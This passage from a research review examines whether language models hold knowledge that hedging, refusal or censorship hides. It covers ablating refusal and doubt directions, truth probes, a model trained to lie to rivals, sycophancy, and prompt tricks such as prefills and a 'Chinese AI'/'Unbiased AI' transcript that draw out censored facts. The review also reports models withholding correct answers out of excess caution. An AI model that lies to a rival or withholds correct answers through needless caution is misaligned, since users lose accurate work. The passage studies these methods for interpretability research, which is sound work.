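|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

With the added doubt, Llama 3.1 8B declined about nine more of every 100 questions, giving roughly seven fewer wrong answers and two fewer correct ones. If subtracting the direction simply reversed this change, about three quarters of the answers it released would be wrong. That figure doesn't apply to natural hedges, because the method deliberately targeted answers that were likely to be wrong. For subtraction, the main experiment measured how doubtful the answers sounded, not how many were correct.

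Random vectors of the same size also reduced Llama's confident errors. On TriviaQA, they cut the rate from 23.3% to 20.1%, nearly as much as the doubt direction, which cut it to 19.0%. On NQ-Open, the doubt direction did much better, cutting the rate from 40.2% to 26.2%, compared with 35.2% for random vectors.

### Recognising a name

Whether a model answers "I don't know" may depend on whether it recognises what the question is about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma 2 on facts about athletes, films, songs and cities. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Using sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, they found features active almost only for one group or the other. The known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan", and the unknown-entity feature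 to the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

They then asked the 2-billion-parameter chat version 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question, and removing the feature's direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent details about a non-existent athlete called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

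The model had failed every test question about these entities, so it had little knowledge to recover. An intervention that makes it answer anyway will probably produce a confident error. For P1, the features existed before post-training, which seems to have connected them to refusal. Post-training may therefore have taught the model to refuse using a judgement it could already make.

P2 is also doubtful. Some of Gemma's attention heads retrieve facts by attending to the entity's name. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention, while strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. The directions therefore affect recall as well as wording. Adding the unknown-entity feature also made Gemma decline a question about a famous basketball player. If that feature activates by mistake, it could block access to a fact the model holds, and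 removing it could restore that access.

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline questions by default. Its "can't answer" features are active whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model gives basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, but outputs an apology when the question is about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. When researchers activated the familiarity features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

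Recognising a name also does not mean that a model has the answer. Without any intervention, Haiku recognised the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy but, when asked for one of his papers, named a famous one that he did not write. This account of Haiku is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question.

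Ferrando and colleagues also found that a small Gemma chat model answered some questions despite some internal sign that it might be wrong, the reverse of concealing an answer it knows. Among the questions it answered, a feature related to unknown or undisclosed information, measured before the model had written anything, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73.

### Making a model more confident

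Kumaran and colleagues come closest to measuring how many correct answers appear when a model expresses less doubt. They let each model decline to answer and warned it that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o got 63.7% of questions right when it had to choose an answer. When it could decline, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and declined 56.6%. If the answers it still gave were unchanged, it withheld about 34 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 23 wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only to 69.1%. Caution therefore hid much of what the model knew, but the prompt had encouraged that caution, and researchers could recover the answers just by removing the option to decline.

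For Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues computed a confidence direction from 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then steered in both directions on 500 other questions:

| | Strongest steering towards doubt | Strongest steering towards confidence |
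|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy when answering | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Correct answers per 100 questions | 19.8 | 49.9 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 13.7 | 43.1 |

Between the two extremes, Gemma gave about 30 more correct answers and 29 more wrong ones. If it knew a share k of these extra answers and guessed the rest from the four options, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.51, so k = 0.34. Even that may be too high, because each question included an unrelated option that was easy to rule out. For instance, "Golden Gate" was an option in a question about who received a scientific award.

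Much of this gain also comes from reversing doubt that the experiment had added. Without steering, Gemma declined only 28.2% of the questions, so steering towards confidence made it answer at most about 21 questions per 100 that it would normally have declined. The comparison between the extremes does not show how many of those answers were correct.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the effect to confidence moving from the option to decline to the real answers, and about a quarter to a change in how much confidence the model required to answer. If so, the direction changes the model's confidence more than its willingness to reveal it, which would count against P2. However, this split is hard to interpret because the probabilities of all five options add up to 1, so anything that makes declining less likely makes the real answers, taken together, more likely.

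### Ambiguous questions and missing evidence

A model can also have reason to hedge when it isn't missing any knowledge. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) distinguish ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty, and find a direction for each without labelled questions. They started with words that express doubt or certainty, estimated which changes in the middle layers would make the model more likely to produce those words, and subtracted the certainty directions from the doubt directions. Steering along the resulting directions can make a model hesitate even over simple questions, so an artificial hedge can hide an easy answer. The experiment does not show whether natural hedges do the same, because it tested only added doubt.

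Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, computed ambiguity directions from the difference in mean activations between ambiguous sentences and clearer rewrites. When they added one of these directions to Llama 3.3 70B, the model described a question about the current Dalai Lama's birth as slightly ambiguous because many people have held the title. It described the question as clear without steering, and still did when they subtracted the direction. Steering improved calibration only occasionally. Fine-tuning that kept changes close to the ambiguity directions improved it more reliably, with little effect on accuracy.

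Removing a model's doubt cannot uncover the correct answer to an ambiguous question, because there are several. In "Where is the bank?", "bank" may mean a riverbank or a financial institution, and a confident reply answers for only one meaning.

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. For each model, they computed a direction from questions it had refused and questions it had answered. Adding this direction raised refusals by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. In the conditions where they also tried random directions and directions from shuffled labels, the real direction raised refusals by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than these controls. None of the models began refusing simple requests to describe an image. Removing this kind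 of refusal would mostly produce unsupported answers, since the images do not contain the information.

Even so, a refusal does not prove that the model noticed what was missing. When Suresh and colleagues told the smallest model to refuse only harmful requests, its refusal rate on these harmless questions rose from 13.9% to 27.1%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate to 87.7%, but up to 30.8% of the fine-tuned model's replies contained both a refusal and an attempted answer. Researchers who count such replies as refusals may later credit an ablation with releasing answers that the replies already contained.

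### Forty hedged answers

Suppose an assistant answers 100 open-ended questions and hedges on 40 of them. Its best guess is right on 25 of the 40. Researchers remove a hedging direction, and the assistant now states 25 correct answers and 15 errors in the same confident tone. Sampling the intact model repeatedly for its best guess could give any of these results:

| Case | How often the most common answer appears | Best guesses that are right | What the hedge did |
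|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 96% of samples on 25 questions, 7% on the other 15 | 24 of the 25, 1 of the 15 | Concealed 24 answers and correctly signalled ignorance on the rest |
| Uncertain | About 62% of samples on all 40 | 25 of 40 | Reported real doubt |
| Overconfident | 95% of samples on all 40 | 25 of 40 | Expressed doubt that the probabilities lacked |

In the mixed case, the model's probabilities distinguish the answers it knows from the ones it doesn't, but it hedges on both equally. If the base model also gives the 24 known answers plainly, post-training concealed them. Removing the hedge everywhere is still harmful, because the model then sounds just as sure of the 15 answers it hardly knows.

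In the uncertain case, nothing in the probabilities picks out the 25 correct answers, so "probably" was the right word for all 40.

The overconfident case is the most misleading. Of the 40 replies, 15 are false, and the doubtful wording matched the model's accuracy better than its probabilities did. Without an answer key, a researcher would infer from the stable replies that the hedge had concealed 40 facts. Hedged answers about consciousness have no answer key, so researchers can't check them this way.

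Whether the hedges were useful depends on the accuracy of the other 60 answers, which were unhedged. If 57 of them are right, unhedged answers are 95% reliable and hedged ones 62.5% reliable, so the user can use the hedges to decide which answers to check. After ablation, the user gets 82 correct answers and 18 errors, with no hedges to help distinguish them. If only 38 of the 60 are right, accuracy is about 63% with or without a hedge, so the hedges gave no useful warning.

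Whether the model should have answered depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses c points and declining earns nothing, answering all 40 questions scores 25 − 15c, which is positive only if c is below 1.67. More generally, a model should answer when its probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o declined half the time when its calibrated confidence was about 77%, which would be the right threshold if an error lost 3.3 points. A model with that threshold will withhold many answers that it would probably get right.

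## Truthfulness directions: reading a belief and changing an answer

A model's probabilities and hedges are only indirect evidence of the knowledge it contains, so researchers have looked for a direction that represents truth. They could use such a direction to check whether a model represents a statement as true, regardless of its answer, or to push the model towards more truthful answers. But "truth direction" has three meanings, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

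### Three kinds of truth direction

Some truth directions separate true statements from false ones, such as "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Germany". Others separate the activations of a model told to be honest from those of a model told to lie. Others earn the name because adding them raises a model's score on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions. The three can come apart even on a simple question. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia:

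| Instruction and reply | Is the statement true? | Did the instruction ask for honesty? | Does TruthfulQA count it as truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be honest, replies "Canberra" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Told to be honest, replies "Sydney" by mistake | No | Yes | No |
| Told to lie, replies "Canberra" anyway | Yes | No | Yes |
| Told to be honest, replies "I have no comment" | It makes no claim | Yes | Yes |

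A probe for instructions to be honest would not detect the mistake in the second row. In the last row, the model gets credit for truthfulness without stating any fact.

### How researchers found them

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no examples labelled true or false. It takes a set of yes–no questions and writes each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions, so that the word itself no longer separates them. Finally, it trains a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising

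loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is near 0, which keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while setting both to 0.5 gives 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered examples before the questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS still reached 83.8% on its activations. The wrong examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS stays accurate despite a misleading context comes mainly from one model.

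Nothing in the CCS loss refers to truth. If each prompt mentions somebody's opinion, the property "agrees with that opinion" also holds for exactly one of the two versions and fits the loss perfectly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", it finds the next most prominent feature, which need not be knowledge. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) has since applied CCS to 16 models, but it used pairs of harmful and safe statements, so its probes may detect harmfulness instead of falsehood. CCS still finds some consistent property, but showing that the property is truth takes separate evidence.

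Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used truth directions to change answers. They trained a probe on every attention head of LLaMA 7B, using 5,918 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA, and the best head separated true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy. They then picked the 48 best heads and shifted the output of each while the model wrote:

new head output = old head output + α · σ · θ

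Here θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is how much activations normally vary along it, and α is the strength, typically 15 to 20. In Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, the intervention raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 32.5% to 65.1%.

Li and colleagues also report that probes on LLaMA were 40 points more accurate than its written answers, and take this as a sign that the model contains knowledge that it doesn't express. But the two accuracies are hard to compare. The probe was trained on TruthfulQA's own answer key and chose between two labels, where guessing gives 50%, while the model had to compose an answer.

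Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*, which treats truthfulness and honesty separately. For truthfulness, they asked a model to consider how truthful a text was. For honesty, they compared activations on the same text under an instruction that called for honesty and one that did not. In both cases, they took the direction along which the differences between paired activations varied most. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, reading the truthfulness direction raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 29.9% to as much as 69.8%.

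However, asking that model to rate the truthfulness of each option in words gave 59.2%, which closes about three quarters of the gap without any access to activations. Much of what looked hidden in this larger model could therefore be obtained by asking. In the 7-billion-parameter model, asking gave only 32.2%, while reading the direction gave 55–59%.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used much simpler material, such as statements that a city is in a country. A probe might detect probable text instead of true text. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark therefore included negated statements, among which the false ones are often more probable than the true ones. They found that a difference-in-means direction separated true from false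 statements about as accurately as other probes did, and that intervening along it could make the models treat false statements as true and vice versa.

### How far the directions generalise

Early work found that some probes trained on plain statements failed on statements containing "not". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) explain why in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, where they probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on plain statements about cities separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, scoring false ones above true ones (AUROC near 0). By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both plain and negated statements.

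In 2024 Bürger and colleagues proposed that models represent truth in two dimensions, with one general direction and one that reverses when a statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues found the two about equally strong at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied. The reversing direction dominated at layer 7, and the general one dominated in later layers. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe one stage of processing. The directions also depend on the model. Marks and Tegmark found that "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions in Llama 2 13B but along a common one in Llama 2 70B.

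Truth probes can transfer poorly to harder statements. Poulis and colleagues recount that *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found good transfer across logical variations of a statement but weaker transfer to trivia and exam questions. They suspected that difficulty was responsible, and tested this with statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. The model still represented whether those statements were true, but along a different direction. Even adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the new truth direction almost perpendicular to the old one.

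Probe results also depend on a statement's wording and context. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements with typos, unusual word order, negation and translation, then trained new probes on the altered versions. In all four model families, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text looked less like ordinary training data, even for questions the model answered correctly. Typos may simply make a statement harder to understand, but because the new probes were trained on the altered text, the decline can't be explained by probes that had learned only the original wording. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that irrelevant sentences before a statement considerably shift its position along truth directions.

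The claim by Marks and Tegmark has therefore held up for short factual statements, in the right layers. It does not extend to a single direction that works for any statement in any prompt. A probe trained on facts about cities is even less reliable for judging a model's claims to be sentient.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues looked for a truth direction that also covers dishonesty in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. But they scored about 0.55, near chance, on sycophantic answers, where the model had abandoned its earlier answer for the user's. A probe trained on all the data did well everywhere, so a more general direction exists, but researchers have to know about a type of dishonesty in advance to find a direction that covers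 it. The consistent concept of truthfulness that Zou and colleagues described therefore holds better across these kinds of truth than across types of dishonesty.

Post-training makes truth probes worse at detecting sycophantic answers. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected these answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. By contrast, Du and colleagues had found that the truth directions for plain statements were very similar before and after post-training.

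When a truth probe fails on a lying model, that does not mean the model has hidden the truth or lost track of it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why with a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model has to report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. A probe trained only on allies might be tracking either the true bit or the required answer, because the two are always the same with allies. They are always opposites with rivals, so a probe that tracks the required answer will get the true bit wrong there.

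Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. The probe trained only on allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000, so the true bit was still readable, and the first probe had been tracking the required answer instead. However, the prompt states the bit, so the second probe may only have found a copy of it. In a version where the model had to work the bit out, a probe trained on both groups was at chance until layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, but the model in that version did not lie reliably.

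### A readable signal that the answer ignores

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, as happened with negated statements in Laubrock's base models. Laubrock copied activations between versions of the models and found that, by the middle layers, the improvement from post-training was located at the tokens after the statement. Post-training had therefore mainly changed how the model turned what it represented into an answer.

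Jayabahu's two probes show that how well a direction reads a belief can differ greatly from how well it changes an answer. On the trained Gemma model, adding the direction that read the true bit perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. On an untrained Gemma that was only instructed to lie, when the true bit was 1, that direction moved the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%. The ally-trained direction, which ranked the true bit backwards, moved it between 16% and 93%.

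Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into sparse autoencoder features. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those to which the model's answers were most sensitive. When Gemma was told to answer falsely, removing features in both groups changed 13–27% of its true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features from only the probe group changed 6%, and removing as many random features changed 1%.

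In a test on 800 statements, removing even the effective features did not improve accuracy. It changed the model's answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" 4 times. The features apparently served as evidence for answering "True", so removing them made the model lean towards "False" whether or not the statement was true.

Steering gives no clearer sign of recovered knowledge. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to Llama 3.1 8B and measured the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of an incorrect one on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 1.05. The general truth direction lowered the log by 0.07. The directions that helped had the largest effect where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. They had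 almost no effect where it favoured the incorrect one, which is where suppressed knowledge would have to be.

### What a higher TruthfulQA score measures

A model can raise its truthfulness score by making fewer claims. *IDEEA* (2026) notes that the usual automatic judge counts replies such as "I have no comment" as true, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and the other 60 incorrectly. If steering makes it decline 40 of the questions it used to get wrong, its truthfulness score rises from 40 to 80. Answering those 40 correctly would also raise the score to 80, but only that change would reveal knowledge.

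TruthfulQA therefore has a separate score for informativeness, and Li and colleagues report the product of the two. Dividing this product by the truthfulness score gives the informativeness implied by their results:

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Correct in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 97% → 89% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
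| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

Vicuna, another fine-tuned version of LLaMA, became noticeably more evasive. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) also found that a Llama 2 chat model became less informative as truth steering got stronger. Alpaca did not become evasive, so empty replies cannot explain why its truthfulness doubled. Simply disturbing the activations cannot explain the improvement either, at least in LLaMA, where random directions left the combined score almost unchanged (30.5% to 31.2%).

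But an informative reply can still be cautious. *DISCO* (2025) gives the example of a question asking which company makes the objectively best razor. Models often answer "Gillette", but the correct answer is that no razor is objectively best. A direction computed from many such answers may make a model more likely to challenge a question's premise, which would raise its score without drawing on any stored fact. This would also explain why Arditi and colleagues saw TruthfulQA scores fall in all 13 models when they removed refusal, since a less cautious model challenges fewer premises. The much smaller gains in multiple choice, where the model cannot write its own cautious reply, also fit this explanation.

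Li and colleagues did find some improvement on other benchmarks. With the TruthfulQA directions added, LLaMA chose the correct answer over a plausible false one for 51.3% of questions from Natural Questions, up from 46.6%, and for 91.1% from TriviaQA, up from 89.6%. Greater caution is unlikely to explain these gains, so steering may have helped the model use some of what it knew. P1 still fails, because LLaMA 7B is a base model and had no post-training that could conceal knowledge. Its false answers came from pretraining on text that repeats popular misconceptions, and the models fine-tuned from it were more truthful.

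### Adding truth or removing an obstacle

Adding a truth direction to a model's activations gives the model a signal it did not produce itself. Suppose the activations have a component of +1 along this direction for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the model answers "true" whenever the component is positive. Adding 3 to the component changes these values to +4 and +2, so the model calls every statement true. If a different direction had been blocking the model's answers, removing it would leave the +1 and −1 in place, and the model could answer both kinds of statement correctly.

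In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), Davide and Collovà compared removing an obstacle with removing a truth signal in Minerva 7B, an Italian chat model. They wrote prompts containing falsehoods about 25 facts. A prompt might assume that Michelangelo painted the Mona Lisa and ask about something else. The model went along with 18 of 25 such assumptions. In 25 of its errors across all the prompts, a method similar to the logit lens ranked the correct name among the top ten words in the later layers.

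Davide and Collovà then removed the direction of the false name from those layers. The model gave the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases, according to human annotators who did not know which intervention they were judging. Removing a random direction, or the direction of an unrelated word or of the correct name, restored no correct answers. Neither did removing the direction of a truth probe, as expected if the probe carries evidence of truth, since removing such evidence can hardly make an answer more truthful. A more informative result is that removing the probe's direction changed only 3 of the 25 replies, though the probe was less accurate in those layers than earlier in the model.

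The 11 corrections are good evidence for P3. The intervention used only the false name, which was already in the prompt, and there are too many possible names for lucky guesses to explain the result. But the obstacle was a single word that differed for each question, rather than a habit instilled by post-training. Davide and Collovà did not test the base model, so P1 remains open. The knowledge was also not well hidden, since the model got only one to four of the 25 facts wrong when a prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth.

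If a direction really is an obstacle, removing it is thus better evidence for suppressed knowledge than adding a truth direction, because the content of the new answer has to come from what remains in the model. The features that Tiwari and colleagues removed supported one of two answers, so removing them pushed the model towards the other, as adding a vector might have. Open questions avoid this problem. An added direction that produced many correct new names would also be good evidence, but the gains so far come mostly from TruthfulQA and from choices between given answers. Models trained to avoid politically sensitive facts allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can ask them open questions with known answers.

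## Politically censored facts: a test with known answers

Chinese developers train their language models to avoid certain political subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When asked about them, a model may refuse, change the subject or say something false. Alibaba, DeepSeek and others publish the weights of such models, so anyone can intervene on their activations. Because the facts are public, researchers can check whether an intervention makes a model answer correctly.

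The models also probably contain many of these facts, because they sometimes state them. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues report that Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, usually answers questions about Uyghurs with falsehoods but occasionally answers correctly. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports that GLM-Z1 9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed, accurate answers to 32 sensitive questions in English but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese. However, a Phi-4 model from Microsoft showed the same pattern of refusals, so a refusal that appears only in Chinese is not by itself a sign of state censorship.

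### Ninety questions and their answer key

Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects. They sampled five replies to each question from Qwen3 32B and had another model score them. A false reply scored near 0, a refusal 50 and a correct reply near 100. They kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, tuned their methods on 10 of them and tested on the other 90.

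Since falsehoods scored lower than refusals, this selection favoured questions that Qwen answers falsely. In the final test, the unmodified Qwen3 32B refused only 6.4% of the time. The researchers expect that removing the refusal direction would have been easily the best method on questions the model always refuses. Their ranking of methods therefore applies mainly to false answers.

To build the answer key, they sampled 20 replies per question from GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these subjects. They split the replies into separate facts and kept those that appeared at least three times and that a second model judged correct. The key has more than 1,500 facts. For a question about why the authorities detained Liu Xiaobo in late 2008, it includes his role in drafting Charter 08, a call for democratic freedoms. The key does not depend on the tested models, as P4 (the premise that the new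 answer is correct) requires, but it could contain mistakes that the Western models share.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The researchers tried two interventions on directions. The first used published versions of the models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. The second added a truthfulness direction while the model wrote. They computed this direction from the same statements placed after an instruction to be factual and after an instruction to be false.

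They compared these with one kind of training and five kinds of prompt:

- Honesty fine-tuning trained the model on honest replies about unrelated subjects.
- A system prompt told the model to be honest or to act as a neutral encyclopedia.
- Few-shot prompting put 16 of the model's own truthful answers to unrelated questions before the new question.
- An assistant prefill started the model's reply for it, usually by rephrasing the question as a statement.
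- A user prefill made the model continue a message from the user instead.
- Next-token completion dropped the chat format. The model had to continue a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" refused the question and an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer it.

The table gives each method's average honesty score, which rates accuracy and completeness from 0 to 100, and the share of replies that contradicted at least one fact in the key. The smaller model is Qwen3 VL 8B Thinking.

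| Method | 32B: honesty | 32B: replies with a falsehood | 8B: honesty | 8B: replies with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 55.2 | 23.4% | 26.1 | 57.8% |
| Adding the truthfulness direction | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| System prompt | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Few-shot prompting | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
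| Assistant prefill | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
| User prefill | 37.9 | 40.6% | 15.5 | 14.9% |
| Next-token completion | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

In the larger model, steering did better than fine-tuning but worse than the two best prompts. With steering, replies stated 61.8% of the facts in the answer key, up from 44.9%. Greater caution can raise a model's TruthfulQA score, but it can't explain this gain, because the model had to state specific facts in response to open questions. The direction came from unrelated statements, so it could not have supplied those facts. This is good evidence for P3, the premise that the model already held the information.

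However, many of these facts were easy to obtain without steering. The researchers pooled ten replies to each question and calculated the share of facts that the model stated more often than it contradicted. This share was 69% for the unmodified Qwen3 32B and 85% for the steered model.

Removing the refusal direction from the 8B model cut refusals from 17.6% to 0.6% of replies, but the share of replies containing a falsehood rose by 12.4 percentage points. If the other replies stayed the same, nearly three quarters of the replies that replaced refusals contained a falsehood. The share of facts stated also rose, from 14.1% to 24.5%. Counting refusals alone would not have shown that both true information and falsehoods became more common.

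In the 32B model, removing the refusal direction made falsehoods less common, but the ablation may not explain all of the improvement, because the developers of the modified models also fine-tuned them lightly to repair any damage. Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary chat dataset, made replies more truthful too. Testing a version with the same fine-tuning but no ablation would separate the two effects.

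Part of the gain from few-shot prompting had little to do with honesty, since filling the context with random chat exchanges instead of truthful answers still raised the honesty score noticeably. The model's censorship may be weaker later in a conversation, or when the prompt looks less like its training examples. Adding random noise to the activations helped very little, so disturbing the model at random is not enough.

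The best prompts worked even better on much larger models. Next-token completion raised the honesty score of DeepSeek R1 from 15.3 to 82.6. Over ten replies, R1 stated 26% of the facts without help, 87% with next-token completion and 92% with few-shot prompting. Neither prompt contained the facts, so these results are stronger evidence of unstated knowledge than the steering results. They also required no access to activations.

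### Asking the model to judge its own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the censored models could recognise their own false replies. They left out replies that were hard to classify and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on true replies with the accuracy on false ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Method | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges its reply as if another model wrote it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
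| Model says whether its last reply was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Honesty-tuned model judges the reply | 79.8% | 85.8% |
| Honesty-tuned model says whether the reply was inaccurate | 61.1% | 63.1% |
| Probe on activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the reply | 91.8% | 96.3% |

The 32B model was much better at spotting its falsehoods than at avoiding them, and it spotted them best when it did not have to treat the reply as its own. This supports P3, though recognising a false statement is easier than producing the true one. The model may also have relied on tone, since a false reply about Xinjiang often sounds like an official statement.

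The probe provides weaker evidence that the models represent the truth of censored statements, though the researchers take its success as further support. They trained it on instructions to be factual or false. In the 32B model, it flagged 86% of false replies but also 43% of true ones. On replies to the ten development questions, its AUROC was about 0.55 for both models, close to chance.

### From recognising a subject to censoring it

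Frank proposes that censorship has three stages. A model detects that a question is politically sensitive, routes it to a policy such as refusing or repeating the official line, and then generates a reply that follows the policy. On this account, post-training installs the routing and leaves the knowledge in place.

To study detection, Frank trained probes on nine open models to separate 24 sensitive prompts from 24 controls. All the probes were 100% accurate, but so were probes that separated food from technology and probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, as expected with so few prompts. Frank therefore trained probes on five political subjects and tested them on a sixth. At each model's best layer, these probes were 94–100% accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels were about 50% accurate.

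The probes evidently detect something that the sensitive subjects share, but that may be China rather than political sensitivity. The sensitive prompts all concern China and the controls concern other places, so a probe that merely recognised questions about China would pass the test. For example, a later version of the prompt set pairs a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 with the same question about the Berlin Wall. This would also explain why the probes worked equally well on Phi-4-mini, which Microsoft had no obvious reason to train in Chinese censorship.

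The evidence for routing is that the models behave differently after detecting the subject. Human reviewers read each model's replies to 32 prompts in Chinese. They found official framing in 94% of Qwen2.5 7B's replies and judged 88% of GLM-4 9B's accurate. Yi 1.5 9B, another Chinese model, never refused the English prompts. These differences show that detection alone does not determine the reply. But if the probes detect only that a question is about China, there is no reason to expect detection to lead to censorship.

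In a follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Frank looked for the components that do the routing. In Qwen3 8B, one attention head in layer 17 attends to the sensitive word, and several later heads depend partly on its output. Copying the layer 17 head's activations from a control prompt into a sensitive one closed only 1.1% of the gap between the two prompts in how likely the model was to give the control's answer. In Phi-4-mini, disabling the equivalent head left 32 of 33 refusals of harmful requests in place, while intervening on ten heads across several layers left 8. Refusal in these models therefore seems to depend on many components, so a change at one point is less likely to remove it cleanly.

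### Few refusals to remove

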